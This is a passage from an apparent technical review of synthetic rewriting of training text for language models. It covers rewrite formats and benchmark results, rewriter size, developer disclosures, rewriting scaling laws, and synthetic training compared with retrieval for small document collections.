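Rewrites work better when mixed with natural text, partly because they lack some of its variety. When Maini and colleagues trained models on rewrites alone, the models became much worse at predicting several kinds of natural text. The rewrites had few of the tags, special characters and unusual styles that appear on real pages. Kang and colleagues also found a slightly narrower vocabulary in synthetic text. But the missing variety can't be the full explanation, because the raw crawl had the word frequencies closest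 to those in the test text, and the model trained on it still did worse than those trained on mixtures.

A speed-up of 5 to 10 times can correspond to a small difference in loss. For a model of fixed size, Kang and colleagues fitted a shorter scaling law, L = E + B/D^β, where D is the amount of data and E is the loss that remains however large D gets. If β is 0.3, ten times as much data only halves the term B/D^β. The curve flattens as D grows, so a small advantage in loss becomes equivalent to a larger and larger multiple of the data. If a mixture has a lower E than web text, as the researchers estimated for the rewritten mixtures, a model trained on it eventually reaches a loss that no amount of web text can match, so the speed-up has no limit.

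Such estimates depend on extrapolation. Kang and colleagues had only 100 billion tokens of each kind of rewrite, but extended their curves to training budgets of 8 trillion tokens. Other curves, fitted to results from models of different sizes trained on 50 billion tokens, suggested that a high share of rewrites would work less well for larger models.

The speed-up was also measured against unfiltered web text, so it is larger than most developers could expect. Rewriting can remove advertisements, broken sentences and repetition, but so can a good filter. Developers who already filter their web text need to know how much rewriting helps after filtering.

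### Which formats help

Niklaus and colleagues tested this with better natural text. Their standard student model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 21 billion tokens. Half of the tokens were original text from FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, taken from documents that a classifier had rated highly for educational value. The other half were rewrites of documents from the same high-rated set, produced by Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. The score is an average over 12 benchmarks in six groups, and only the differences between scores matter here.

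| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Half maths problems with solutions | 15.31 |
| Half tables, each with a question and answer | 14.83 |
| Half varied questions and answers (a Nemotron-CC prompt) | 14.58 |
| Half lists of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Half tutorials | 14.30 |
| DCLM web text only | 13.77 |
| Half continuations of the source text | 13.73 |
| Half improved drafts, written after a planning step | 13.72 |
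| Half condensed versions (a Nemotron-CC prompt) | 13.17 |
| Half Wikipedia-style paraphrases (a Nemotron-CC prompt) | 13.14 |
| Half lists of facts (a Nemotron-CC prompt) | 13.11 |
| Half summaries | 13.01 |
| High-rated FineWeb text only | 11.82 |
| Half extracted knowledge (a Nemotron-CC prompt) | 11.81 |

The gain depends on which natural corpus is the baseline. The FineWeb text used in the mixtures scored 11.82 by itself. Maths problems improved on that by about 3.5 points, and every other format except extracted knowledge gave some improvement. But a developer could have trained on DCLM instead, which scored 13.77. Against DCLM, maths problems gained only 1.5 points, and seven of the eight older prompts gave no improvement.

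Rewriting DCLM itself helped less. When Niklaus and colleagues turned DCLM documents into tutorials and mixed them with DCLM, the model scored 13.69, about the same as with DCLM alone. A model trained on the same tutorials mixed with the FineWeb text scored 14.77. Part of the gain may therefore come from combining two different corpora, and testing a plain mixture of DCLM and FineWeb would show how much. Maths problems or tables made from DCLM might do better than tutorials.

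Rewriting can also make poor documents useful. A model trained on text that the classifier had rated as low quality scored 8.83, compared with 11.82 for high-rated text. Replacing half of the high-rated text with tutorials made from the low-rated text raised the score to 12.99. Tutorials made from high-rated text did better, at 14.30. DatologyAI also found that good sources produced better rewrites, but the difference was smaller. Models trained on a mix of good web text and rewrites scored 48.6% when the rewrites came from poor sources and 49.2% when they came from good ones.

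*Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) reports a stronger dependence on the source, with rewriting helping most when the original text was already good. The study continued the pretraining of models on Portuguese text and tested them on 44 tasks. It used one rewriter and did not repeat its runs with different random seeds, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In NVIDIA's experiments, low-quality text gained more from rewriting, but there the rewrites replaced the low-quality text.

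Researchers also disagree on how much of the training mixture should be rewritten. Kang and colleagues recommend about 30%, although their detailed search tested no value between 20% and 50%. Niklaus and colleagues tried shares from 10% to 90% in steps of ten percentage points and got the best scores between 60% and 80%. The two teams used different rewrites and measured different things. A high share of rewrites leaves less ordinary web text in the mixture, which raises the loss on such text but may barely lower scores on a benchmark made of questions. The best share could also change when documents or computing power are scarce, and *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) studies that setting.

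### What the benchmarks reward

The most successful rewrites put web text into question-and-answer form, which is also the form of many benchmarks. A model trained on these rewrites may score better because its training data resembles the test, even if it has learned no more about the world.

The results on individual tests support this concern. On SQuAD v2, which tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage, the maths format scored 53.81 and DCLM scored 42.56. SQuAD v2 makes up about a twelfth of the average, so it contributed roughly 0.9 points of the format's 1.5-point lead. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, the maths format scored 7.68 and DCLM scored 9.25. All four new formats scored lower than DCLM on HellaSwag and on a test of everyday physical reasoning.

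DatologyAI tried to measure the effect of style without using synthetic text. It increased the share of natural conversations, customer support pages and question-and-answer forums in a web corpus from about 4% to 50%. The average score rose from 43.2% to 44.1%, and nearly all of that gain was present at a share of 20%. In similar short runs, its rewriting method, BeyondWeb, scored about five points higher than repeated web text. Conversational style therefore seems to explain some of the improvement from rewriting, but not most of it. Kang and colleagues' results are also evidence against a purely stylistic explanation, because training on their mixtures improved the prediction of ordinary text.

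Benchmarks may also miss errors in the rewrites. Niklaus and colleagues compared six families of small rewriters, and the models trained on rewrites from SmolLM2, a Hugging Face model with 1.7 billion parameters, scored best. They averaged 16.55 over the four new formats, compared with 14.49 for those trained on rewrites from Qwen 3, an Alibaba model of the same size. But when asked to write maths problems, SmolLM2 got 57% of its equations right, compared with 79% for Qwen 3, and 23% of SmolLM2's outputs contained no digits. Given an article about the architect Paul Revere Williams, it wrote a question asking who he was and gave a short biography as the "solution".

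The researchers attribute SmolLM2's advantage to its more varied outputs. Of 10,000 problems from Qwen 3, 7,619 began with the same ten characters, and there were only 40 different openings, compared with 1,897 from SmolLM2. Its developers had also trained it on rewriting tasks, which may have helped. Most of its advantage came from the reading tests. Students this small can do little arithmetic, so their scores are weak evidence of how much false equations might harm a larger model.

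### Small students and short runs

Niklaus and colleagues checked their results on student models with 0.5 to 6.2 billion parameters. Mixing in tables written by SmolLM2 raised the score by 4.7 to 5.2 points over the FineWeb text at every size. Repeating the runs with different random seeds changed the scores by less than half a point, so chance doesn't explain the gain. But every student trained on the same 21 billion tokens. The largest got 3.4 tokens per parameter, far below the usual 20, and commercial models are often trained on hundreds or thousands. A format that speeds up early learning may add much less by the end of a long run.

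DatologyAI ran longer experiments. It trained a model with 1 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, and models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens each. In all of them, 40% of the tokens were synthetic and the rest came from RedPajama. These are the average scores on 14 tests:

| Synthetic text in the mixture | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 53.5% | 56.6% |
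| Questions and answers in the style of WRAP | 52.5% | 55.3% | 58.4% |
| Cosmopedia | 52.2% | 55.8% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-CC rewrites of high-quality text | 54.3% | 58.8% | 61.1% |
| BeyondWeb | 57.4% | 60.8% | 63.7% |

The gains did not shrink as the models grew. Variety of format mattered more in long training runs. Rewriting everything as questions and answers helped early, but the gains then levelled off, while the lead of BeyondWeb, which uses many formats, over RedPajama kept growing at 8 billion parameters.

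DatologyAI sells data curation, however, and BeyondWeb is part of its product. The company has not released the dataset, so other researchers can't repeat the comparison. BeyondWeb rewrote a selected part of DCLM, while the WRAP-style rewrites came from RedPajama, so better source documents probably explain some of BeyondWeb's lead over them. The comparison with Nemotron-CC is fairer because those rewrites also came from carefully selected text.

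### Does a larger rewriter help?

If students mainly learned from the rewriter's knowledge, a larger rewriter should produce better training data. Niklaus and colleagues tested this by using five sizes of Gemma 3 to rewrite text in the maths format. The last two columns show results on individual tests for the student with 1.2 billion parameters.

| Rewriter's parameters | Average, 1.2-billion student | Average, 6.2-billion student | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Reading (SQuAD v2) |
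|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 13.80 | 14.39 | 10.60 | 44.42 |
| 1 billion | 15.31 | 16.85 | 12.36 | 53.81 |
| 4 billion | 15.06 | 16.69 | 13.51 | 46.03 |
| 12 billion | 14.68 | 17.06 | 13.96 | 43.39 |
| 27 billion | 14.76 | 16.69 | 14.30 | 42.08 |

The average scores stop improving once the rewriter reaches about 1 billion parameters, but the arithmetic scores rise with every increase in size. The reading score falls between the 1- and 27-billion-parameter rewriters, which lowers the average by about one point, more than the difference between their averages. A developer who cares mainly about mathematics might reasonably choose the larger rewriter.

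Harder instructions also need a more capable model. With one older prompt, the rewriter has to plan and reflect before it improves a draft. A rewriter with 4 billion parameters scored 14.58 with this prompt, against 13.73 for one with 1 billion, and larger rewriters did no better than the 4-billion one.

Other teams found that the benefit of a larger rewriter levelled off at somewhat larger sizes. DatologyAI rewrote text with versions of Llama 3 that had 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Models trained on the results averaged 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2%, against a baseline of 45.5%. The largest rewriter therefore gave about twice the benefit of the smallest, but most of that increase came by 3 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter rewriter beat a 3-billion-parameter one. A 70-billion-parameter rewriter was no better than the 8-billion one for questions and answers,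 and worse for polished prose.

A model's general ability is a poor predictor of how well it rewrites text for training. DatologyAI compared four rewriters with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the one with the lowest benchmark scores, OLMo-2-7B, produced the best training data. Together with the results on size, this suggests that the new wording matters more than the rewriter's extra knowledge, at least for general tests.

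Some knowledge probably passes from the rewriter to the student. In the WRAP experiments, training on question-and-answer rewrites alone raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 34.1% to 44.0%. Maini and colleagues suggest that the rewriter, Mistral-7B, had corrected misconceptions in the text. Even a rewriter with 1 billion parameters has usually been trained on far more text than these students, so it can still be the stronger model.

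The compute needed for rewriting depends heavily on the choice of rewriter. Maini and colleagues estimated that generating 85 billion tokens with Mistral-7B took about 25,000 GPU-hours, nearly as much as the 30,000 they estimated for training a 13-billion-parameter model. With SmolLM2 and newer chips, Niklaus and colleagues generated 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours. They estimated that an earlier 400-billion-token dataset, rewritten by a 70-billion-parameter model, took about 352,000 GPU-hours. Developers can also reuse the rewrites to train many models, which spreads the compute across them.

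### What developers disclose

Rewriting is now common in large training runs. According to DatologyAI, the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 had all reported substantial use of rewriting or meaningful gains from it by 2025. Some technical reports give amounts, but few include enough detail to calculate what share of the training tokens a model wrote.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model that NVIDIA trained on 25 trillion tokens. NVIDIA had previously rewritten only the best tier of its web text, but this time it also rewrote the next tier with five prompts, producing 2.1 trillion new tokens. It used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. NVIDIA also translated web pages from nine languages into English. After training had begun, it found that its quality classifiers were giving high scores to uninformative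 translations, including advertisements, and it removed about 10.6% of the tokens in the translated dataset before releasing it.

The same corpus combines several kinds of signal. For code, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rewrote Python files, and a program checked the results for syntax errors and assessed their quality. This adds a verifier, although code can pass such checks and still do the wrong thing. For science, a much larger Qwen3 model read a passage, wrote a difficult question inspired by it, and then answered the question without seeing the passage. NVIDIA kept 4.3 million of these examples (about 31.7 billion tokens). The answers draw on the larger model's knowledge and reasoning, so they are distillation rather than rewriting.

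*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes the largest disclosed amount of synthetic training text, more than 8 trillion tokens that DatologyAI generated for the American developer Arcee AI. About 6.5 trillion were rewritten web text, 1 trillion were in languages other than English and 800 billion were code. The training mixtures had 10 and 20 trillion tokens, so synthetic text was probably a large part of at least one of them.

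Other developers reuse NVIDIA's public datasets. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a corpus of about 12.5 trillion tokens, roughly 70% of it from the Nemotron collections. Those collections contain both natural and synthetic text, so the synthetic share can't be determined from that figure. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes training for several epochs on Nemotron-CC's rewrites and best natural text, while leaving out its large pools of medium-quality web text. Its developers preferred repeating the rewrites to using more of the available natural text.

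## How much more can be learned from a fixed set of documents?

Researchers study what happens when natural text runs out by training a model on a small corpus with far more computation than one pass over it needs. In these experiments, training on rewrites of the corpus keeps improving the model after repeating the original text has stopped helping. The size of the gain depends on how researchers measure it and on what the rewriting model had already learned.

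### Many rewrites of each document

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tried to train the best possible model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, drawn from 164,000 DCLM documents. They put no limit on computation and adjusted the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs until no single change lowered the loss. Without synthetic text, their lowest loss was 3.55.

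They then had Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, rewrite each document several times in the style of Wikipedia, and trained on a mixture of originals and rewrites. The loss fell as the number of rewrites grew, but had nearly levelled off at 3.41 by 32 rewrites per document. They tested the student on ordinary web text without any rewrites, so it did not gain merely by learning the rewriter's style.

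A drop of 0.14 is hard to interpret, so Kim and colleagues converted it into data efficiency, which is how many times more natural text standard training would need to reach the same loss. They used a scaling law from earlier work, L = 1.89 + 1.30/D^0.23, where D is the amount of natural text and 1.89 is the loss that no amount of text removes. Solving for D gives:

data efficiency = ((old loss − 1.89) / (new loss − 1.89))^(1/0.23)

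With losses of 3.55 and 3.41, this comes to about 1.47, or 1.48 with the unrounded losses. Training on the 200 million tokens and their rewrites was therefore about as effective as training on 296 million natural tokens. The average rewrite was 708 tokens long, so 32 for each document made about 3.7 billion tokens. Adding these rewrites had about the same effect as adding 96 million tokens from the web.

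The arrangement of the rewrites also mattered. Training normally shuffles documents, which scatters the rewrites of one page across the corpus. Kim and colleagues instead joined all the rewrites of a page into one long document, with the original page at the end. In another method, they cut each original into equal pieces and had Llama explain, at every cut, the background knowledge and reasoning that led from the text before it to the text after it. The table shows the results with 32 rewrites or explanations per document.

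| Synthetic text | Data efficiency | Equivalent natural text | Accuracy gain on three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled rewrites | 1.48 | 296 million tokens | 5% |
| Rewrites joined into one document | 1.64 | 328 million tokens | 6% |
| Original with explanations inserted | 1.80 | 360 million tokens | 9% |

Putting the original page last worked slightly better than putting it first. The original usually contains more detail than its rewrites, so when it comes last, the student has to predict details that the rewrites may lack. Kim and colleagues suspect that the student learns more from this harder task, in line with the work on epiplexity. The student could read only 4,096 tokens at a time and never saw a whole joined document. Joining lowered the loss even on short test documents of at most 621 tokens.

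Joined documents also delayed overfitting. With 32 rewrites, the best run on shuffled text made 16 passes over the originals, while the best runs on joined documents made 32 passes and used a larger share of synthetic text (90% instead of 75%). They therefore trained for about five times as many steps. When Kim and colleagues trained on joined documents with the settings that suited shuffled rewrites, joining still helped, but the improvement no longer grew with the number of rewrites.

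### What the outside rewriter contributes

Llama 3.1 8B has about 27 times as many parameters as the student, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as much text as the student had. Some of the gain could therefore be distillation. This is a particular concern for the inserted explanations, because Llama was prompted to add background knowledge missing from the page. Kim and colleagues needed an outside rewriter because a model trained on 200 million tokens can't reliably follow instructions to rewrite a page.

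They argue that distillation is not the whole explanation, partly because students with 1.5 billion parameters gained more from the same synthetic text than students with 300 million, by at least 0.06 in loss. If rewrites helped only because the student was weak, the stronger student should have gained less. But the larger students also trained on 200 million tokens and remained far weaker than Llama, so this is weak evidence about students close to their rewriter's level.

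They also cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B trained on a 1.3-million-token collection of articles and short books. Repeating the originals raised its accuracy on questions about them by up to 3.5%, while training on its own rewrites of them raised it by 16.6%. This is better evidence because no stronger model was involved, although Llama had already learned to read and write from trillions of other tokens.

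Another test averaged the predictions of several models, which usually lowers the loss. Text sampled from an earlier copy of the student improved a single model but not the average of many. Rewrites lowered the estimated loss of a very large group of models by at least 0.12, so they do more than even out chance differences between training runs. However, knowledge from a stronger teacher could have the same effect.

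Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, tried to keep the rewriter's own knowledge out of the text. Their method, SynPro, starts from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, and uses reinforcement learning to improve its rewrites. The reward combines three scores:

- **Quality** is a small model's rating of how well written the rewrite is.
- **Faithfulness** measures whether the rewrite keeps to its source.
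- **Influence** estimates how useful the rewrite would be to the student at its current stage. It is the amount by which the student's loss on the rewrite falls after some training on a separate reference set.

Whenever the student stops improving, SynPro updates the rewriter and adds a new batch of rewrites to the training text.

The students had 400 million, 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters, and each had a tenth of the natural text recommended under the 20-to-1 ratio. The smallest averaged 46.8% on nine tests when it repeated its text, 50.3% with SynPro, and 51.2% when trained on fresh natural text throughout. Yu and Xiong calculate that SynPro gave this student 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repetition did. The figures for the larger students were 3.7 and 3.4, and with SynPro both students slightly outscored models trained on an equal amount of fresh text.

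These multiples look much larger than the 1.80 from inserted explanations, but they are based on test accuracy, whereas Kim's team measured loss on ordinary web text. Results also vary by test. At 2 billion parameters, SynPro beat fresh text by 5.6 points on CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, but trailed it by 2.6 points on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the likely continuation of a passage. The influence score used FLAN, a collection of tasks phrased as instructions, as its reference set. FLAN does not overlap with the tests, but it probably pushed the rewriter towards text in a similar form.

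SynPro provides some evidence against distillation as the main cause. For the smallest student, the full method closed 79% of the gap between repetition and fresh text, compared with only 39% without the faithfulness score. If the gain came from the rewriter's own knowledge, stopping it from adding that knowledge should have made the results worse. But the reinforcement learning may have helped mainly by removing a weak model's mistakes, since it raised the share of the rewriter's question-and-answer texts that were faithful to their source from 35% to 96%.

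### A scaling law for rewriting

Rewriting takes computation that could have gone into a larger student or a longer training run. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, by Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, gives a formula for choosing how much to rewrite:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

The first two terms are the same as in the Chinchilla law, where N is the number of parameters in the student and D is the number of training tokens. R, the rewrite fraction, is the share of training tokens that are rewrites, and T is the number of distinct natural tokens available.

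E(R) replaces Chinchilla's constant E with a minimum loss that depends on the mixture:

E(R) = E₀ − λₙ log(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ log(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

This approximates the mismatch between the training mixture and the test text. The λₙ term grows as rewrites displace natural text, and the λₛ term shrinks as rewrites add material that is rare in natural text. The constant ρₙ describes how well rewrites can replace natural text, and ρₛ how well natural text can replace rewrites. If both were zero, the mismatch would be smallest at R = λₛ/(λₙ + λₛ). For instance, if λₙ were twice λₛ, the best mixture would contain one third rewrites. This helps explain why mixtures often do better than either kind of text alone.

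F is the penalty for repeating natural text, which Roberts and colleagues adapted from the work of Lovelace and colleagues:

F(R, D, T) = P × (1 − R)^s × max(0, (1 − R)D/T − 1)

P and s are fitted constants. A student trains on (1 − R)D natural tokens, which amounts to (1 − R)D/T passes over the natural text. Subtracting one gives the number of repeated passes. Suppose a developer has 5 billion distinct natural tokens and trains a student on 60 billion tokens in total. With natural text alone, the student makes 12 passes, 11 of them repeats. If half the training tokens are rewrites, it makes six passes, five of them repeats. The penalty is zero when there is enough natural text to avoid repeating any.

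The computation needed for training and rewriting together is:

C = 6ND + 4NᵣRD

Nᵣ is the number of parameters in the rewriter, and the first term is the usual training compute. The rewriter uses about 2 operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and the formula assumes that a rewrite is as long as its source. Rewriting therefore increases training compute by a fraction of ⅔ × R × Nᵣ/N. At a rewrite fraction of 0.32, a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter adds about 5% for a student with 7 billion parameters, and a rewriter as large as the student adds about 21%.

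The formula counts all the compute for rewriting toward one student and leaves out the compute for training the rewriter. It also counts writing a token as no more work than reading one, although writing can be slower because memory speed often limits it.

Roberts and colleagues first applied the law to a setting with plentiful natural text. They used FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, and FinePhrase, the rewrites that Niklaus and colleagues had made with SmolLM2. They fitted the law to small runs and estimated the rewrite fraction that would give the lowest loss on Paloma, a collection of 16 kinds of text. The estimated optimum rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 operations to 32% at 10^22. One reason is that the rewriter stayed at 1.7 billion parameters while the students grew, so rewriting took a smaller share of the compute. At a rewrite fraction of 32%, it would add 36%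 to the training compute of a student with 1 billion parameters but less than 2% for one with 22 billion.

To test the prediction, they trained four models at 10^22 operations, with rewrite fractions of 0, 0.32, 0.5 and 1. The model at 0.32 had the lowest loss, within 1.1% of the forecast. It had 22 billion parameters, which is evidence against Qin and colleagues' projection that paraphrases would stop helping models with more than 7 billion.

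This student predicted text better than SmolLM2, its rewriter, on 10 of the 16 sources, with about a tenth of SmolLM2's training computation. A rewriter's ability therefore does not set an upper limit on the student's. But the student trained on natural text alone also beat SmolLM2 on six sources, and SmolLM2 had a slightly better average than either student.

Some of the improvement probably came from distillation. Programming code accounted for about a third of the average gain from adding rewrites, and SmolLM2's developers had trained it on large collections of code that FineWeb-Edu lacks. On tests of code and mathematics, the estimated best rewrite fraction rose to 100%. Measuring how much a student can gain without such outside knowledge requires a rewriter trained on the same documents as the student.

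### Rewriting by a model trained on the same text

Roberts and colleagues therefore ran a second set of experiments with only 5 billion natural tokens. For each student size, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, they trained a rewriter of the same size with one pass over those tokens. They then taught it to follow the rewriting prompts by training it briefly on 1,000 documents from the corpus that GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, had rewritten. The rewriter then turned the corpus into mathematical explanations, FAQs, tables and tutorials.

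The students trained with compute budgets equivalent to 3 to 24 passes over the 5 billion tokens, including the compute used to generate the rewrites. With natural text alone, the loss began to rise once the budget exceeded three passes, but adding rewrites prevented this. At every size, the best mixture reached a lower loss than the best run on natural text alone, even if the natural-text run could stop before it overfitted.

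For the 3-billion-parameter student, the best rewrite fraction tested rose from 13% with the smallest budget to 71% with the largest. After rewriting, the largest budget left enough for about 82 billion training tokens. About 24 billion of these were natural text, or nearly five passes over the corpus, and the other 58 billion were rewrites, or between 11 and 12 new versions of it. Using the whole budget on natural text would have meant 24 passes.

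This is the cleanest test so far of whether a model can extract more from the same source. The rewriter was no larger than the student, had less training and had learned from the same documents. No verifier checked its rewrites for correctness. The only outside text was 7 million tokens from GLM-5.2, about 0.14% of the corpus, which could teach the rewriter to follow the prompts but could add little new knowledge about the world. Almost all the gain must therefore have come from further computation on the original 5 billion tokens. This is close to having each student write its own paraphrases, and it shows that new wording can help without a stronger teacher.

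The advantage varied by task. Rewrites made models better at predicting correct answers in mathematics and code at every budget. On general question answering, natural text alone was slightly better at budgets of up to six passes. Rewrites also helped less in experiments with DCLM, which suggests that some natural corpora leave less room for improvement.

The law was less accurate for the largest student. It predicted that a rewrite fraction of 47% would be best at the two largest budgets, but 71% worked better, and using 47% at the largest budget would have raised the loss by about 1.1%. Roberts and colleagues also tested only one small corpus in detail. Expecting the same gains with trillions of natural tokens and a model hundreds of times larger is still an extrapolation.

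### Learning from related documents

Rewriting works on one document at a time, but documents are also related to each other. A research paper and a program that implements it describe the same idea in different ways. Ordinary pretraining treats them as separate texts, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, tried to recover what their relationship can teach. The method has three steps:

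1. A small model converts every document into a list of numbers that represents its content. Documents with similar numbers form pairs.
2. A model that has already trained on the corpus learns to write one document of a pair when given the other. This model is called the synthesiser.
3. The synthesiser receives documents from the corpus and writes a new, related document for each. A new model then trains on the original and synthetic text together.

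Nobody tells the synthesiser how to transform a document. Given a guide to coffeehouses in San Diego, it wrote an essay about espresso machines on one attempt and a promotional article comparing the city with New York on another. Yang and colleagues suggest that it learns to infer the concept that related documents share. If d₁ and d₂ are two documents about the same concept c, then:

P(d₂|d₁) = Σ P(d₂|c) × P(c|d₁), summed over all possible concepts

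To predict d₂ well, the synthesiser must infer from d₁ which concepts are likely and then what else people might write about them. The experiments did not directly test this interpretation of the results.

The researchers compared their method with training for 20 passes over the same natural text and with training on much more natural text. The table gives average accuracy on six question-answering tests.

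| | 3 billion parameters, 200 billion training tokens | 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion training tokens | 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct natural tokens | 10 billion | 50 billion | 50 billion |
| Synthetic share of training | 37.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Accuracy with repetition | 47.7% | 55.4% | 58.3% |
| Gain from synthetic text | 2.3 points | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |
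| Gain from more natural text | 5.5 points | 1.7 points | 2.3 points |
| Synthetic documents with factual errors | 15.1% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

At a trillion training tokens, the best synthetic share was 250 billion tokens for the larger model and 125 billion for the smaller one. This may be because the larger synthesiser also wrote better text, with fewer factual errors and fewer documents that strayed from the topic. Even the best synthetic text was less reliable than its natural source, in which 1.8% of sampled documents contained factual errors.

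The synthetic text gave about half the accuracy gain that more natural text gave (48% for the smaller model and 58% for the larger). It helped less with predicting ordinary web text. On one collection of such text, it gave about a sixth of the improvement in perplexity for the smaller model and under a third for the larger. The comparison also slightly favors the method. Yang and colleagues describe the model trained on more natural text as having 20 times as much distinct text, but in the trillion-token runs they had only 482 billion tokens for it, a little under ten times as much.

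No stronger model wrote any of the text, so this experiment is also good evidence that a model can learn more from the same documents. It is less controlled than the tests with same-size rewriters, because it matched the number of training tokens but did not count the computation needed to produce the synthetic ones. Using Roberts and colleagues' formula, writing a quarter of the training tokens with a model as large as the student would add about 17% to the computation.

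In *WRAP++* (2026), a model writes questions that combine facts from two documents. Pairing documents at random gave little improvement over rewriting each document separately, because the model invented connections between unrelated texts. The method therefore uses the structure of the web to find documents about related people, places or things.

### Small specialist collections

A company may want a model to learn a few hundred internal documents, a much smaller collection than any pretraining corpus. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, treats this as a companion problem to synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. The model has already learned the language and much about the world, but it still has to learn facts that may appear only once.

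*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3 8B on 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions about 265 articles and short books, which contain 1.3 million tokens in total. Without access to the documents, the model answered 39.5% correctly. Further training on the documents slightly lowered its accuracy. Training on paraphrases helped, but the gains grew slowly as the number of paraphrases increased.

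Their method, EntiGraph, gets more variety by asking about relationships. GPT-4 Turbo lists the people, places and concepts in a document, then takes two or three at a time and writes about how they relate in that document. A linear algebra textbook might yield the entities "vector" and "linear space", and the model would explain that a vector is an element of a linear space. A document with 50 entities has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, so a short source can produce a lot of text. EntiGraph turned the 1.3 million tokens into 455 million, and training on the larger set raised accuracy to 56.2%.

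A simple mathematical model shows how this can help without adding facts. Suppose a book states that Anna is Ben's sister and, much later, that Ben works for Clara. A student might memorise both facts but never connect Anna with Clara. EntiGraph can write about Anna and Clara together and state their connection directly. In the mathematical model, the student memorises only the relationships it reads, and the synthetic text gradually adds every relationship that follows from a chain of stated ones.

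If each entity links to an average of λ others, the share of all pairs that such chains connect in a very large collection is:

C = (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1))

For λ = 2, ρ is about 0.20 and C is about 0.63. Only a tiny share of the relationships appear directly in the source, but about 63% of all pairs follow from it. The other 37% require outside information. The model predicts that accuracy rises quickly at first, then more slowly, and finally levels off. Its formula fits the measured results up to 455 million tokens.

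GPT-4 Turbo is much stronger than the student, so distillation could contribute here too. But without the documents, GPT-4 scored only 51.3% on the questions, less than the trained student, so most of what the student learned must have come from the documents. With the documents, GPT-4 scored 86.1%. It was far better than Llama at interpreting them, and the text it wrote probably reflects some of that ability.

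### Learning documents or looking them up

The usual alternative is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the collection for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt when someone asks a question. In the EntiGraph experiment, the original Llama model scored 60.4% with retrieval, and the model trained on synthetic text scored 56.2% without access to the documents. Training alone produced 80% as much improvement as retrieval. Using both raised the score to 62.6%.

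In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined why training fell short. They used the same documents and questions to compare paraphrases, EntiGraph, question-and-answer pairs, and Active Reading, in which a model proposes ways of studying a document and then follows them to rewrite it. They generated up to 700 million tokens. Used alone, each method performed worse than retrieval even after its gains levelled off.

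Replacing an 8-billion-parameter generator with a 70-billion-parameter one improved results from synthetic documents by an average of 4.5% but hardly changed results from question-and-answer pairs. Han and colleagues inferred that documents mainly teach facts, while questions also teach the model how to recall them, so they mixed equal amounts of question-and-answer pairs and Active Reading documents. With 700 million tokens, the student reached 67.0%, compared with 65.3% for the same model with retrieval. Asking the generator to focus each document on a particular question made the documents more varied and raised the score to 68.2%.

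The researchers checked the explanation by replacing the questions with ones about an unrelated set of medical records. Even these questions gave better results than training on documents alone, which suggests that the student model had learned a general skill of recall. Questions about the right documents worked even better, so they also taught facts.

The final recipe beat retrieval in five of six comparisons, and combining the two worked best in all six. The documents were the articles and books, patient records (LongHealth) and company financial reports (FinanceBench).

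| Collection | Student | Synthetic training | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles and books | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 65.3% | 69.7% |
| Articles and books | Qwen3 8B | 70.1% | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| Patient records | Llama 3.1 8B | 71.2% | 70.0% | 80.3% |
| Patient records | Qwen3 8B | 76.7% | 73.7% | 82.3% |
| Financial reports | Llama 3.1 8B | 52.6% | 48.0% | 54.3% |
| Financial reports | Qwen3 8B | 55.5% | 58.8% | 60.2% |

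Some of the margins are too small to show which method is better. The test on financial reports had only 150 questions, so each score has a standard error of about four percentage points. The comparison also favours training because a much larger model wrote the small model's training text from the documents, while the retrieval system relied on the small model alone to interpret them. The mixed recipe did substantially worse with data from the 8-billion-parameter generator.

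Han and colleagues estimate from fitted curves that larger students need less synthetic text to match retrieval. On the articles and books, a model with 14 billion parameters would need 102 times as many synthetic tokens as the collection contains, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters would need 813 times as many.

The computation is modest for a collection of this size. Generating 700 million tokens with the 70-billion-parameter model and training the 8-billion-parameter student on them would take 18.5 hours on one NVIDIA H100 chip at its theoretical peak speed, and considerably longer in practice. Retrieval doesn't require training the model on the documents and can use a new one as soon as it is indexed, so it is easier for a collection that changes often. Combining training with retrieval makes more sense when the collection is stable and people consult it heavily.

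## Can model-written examples replace human demonstrations?

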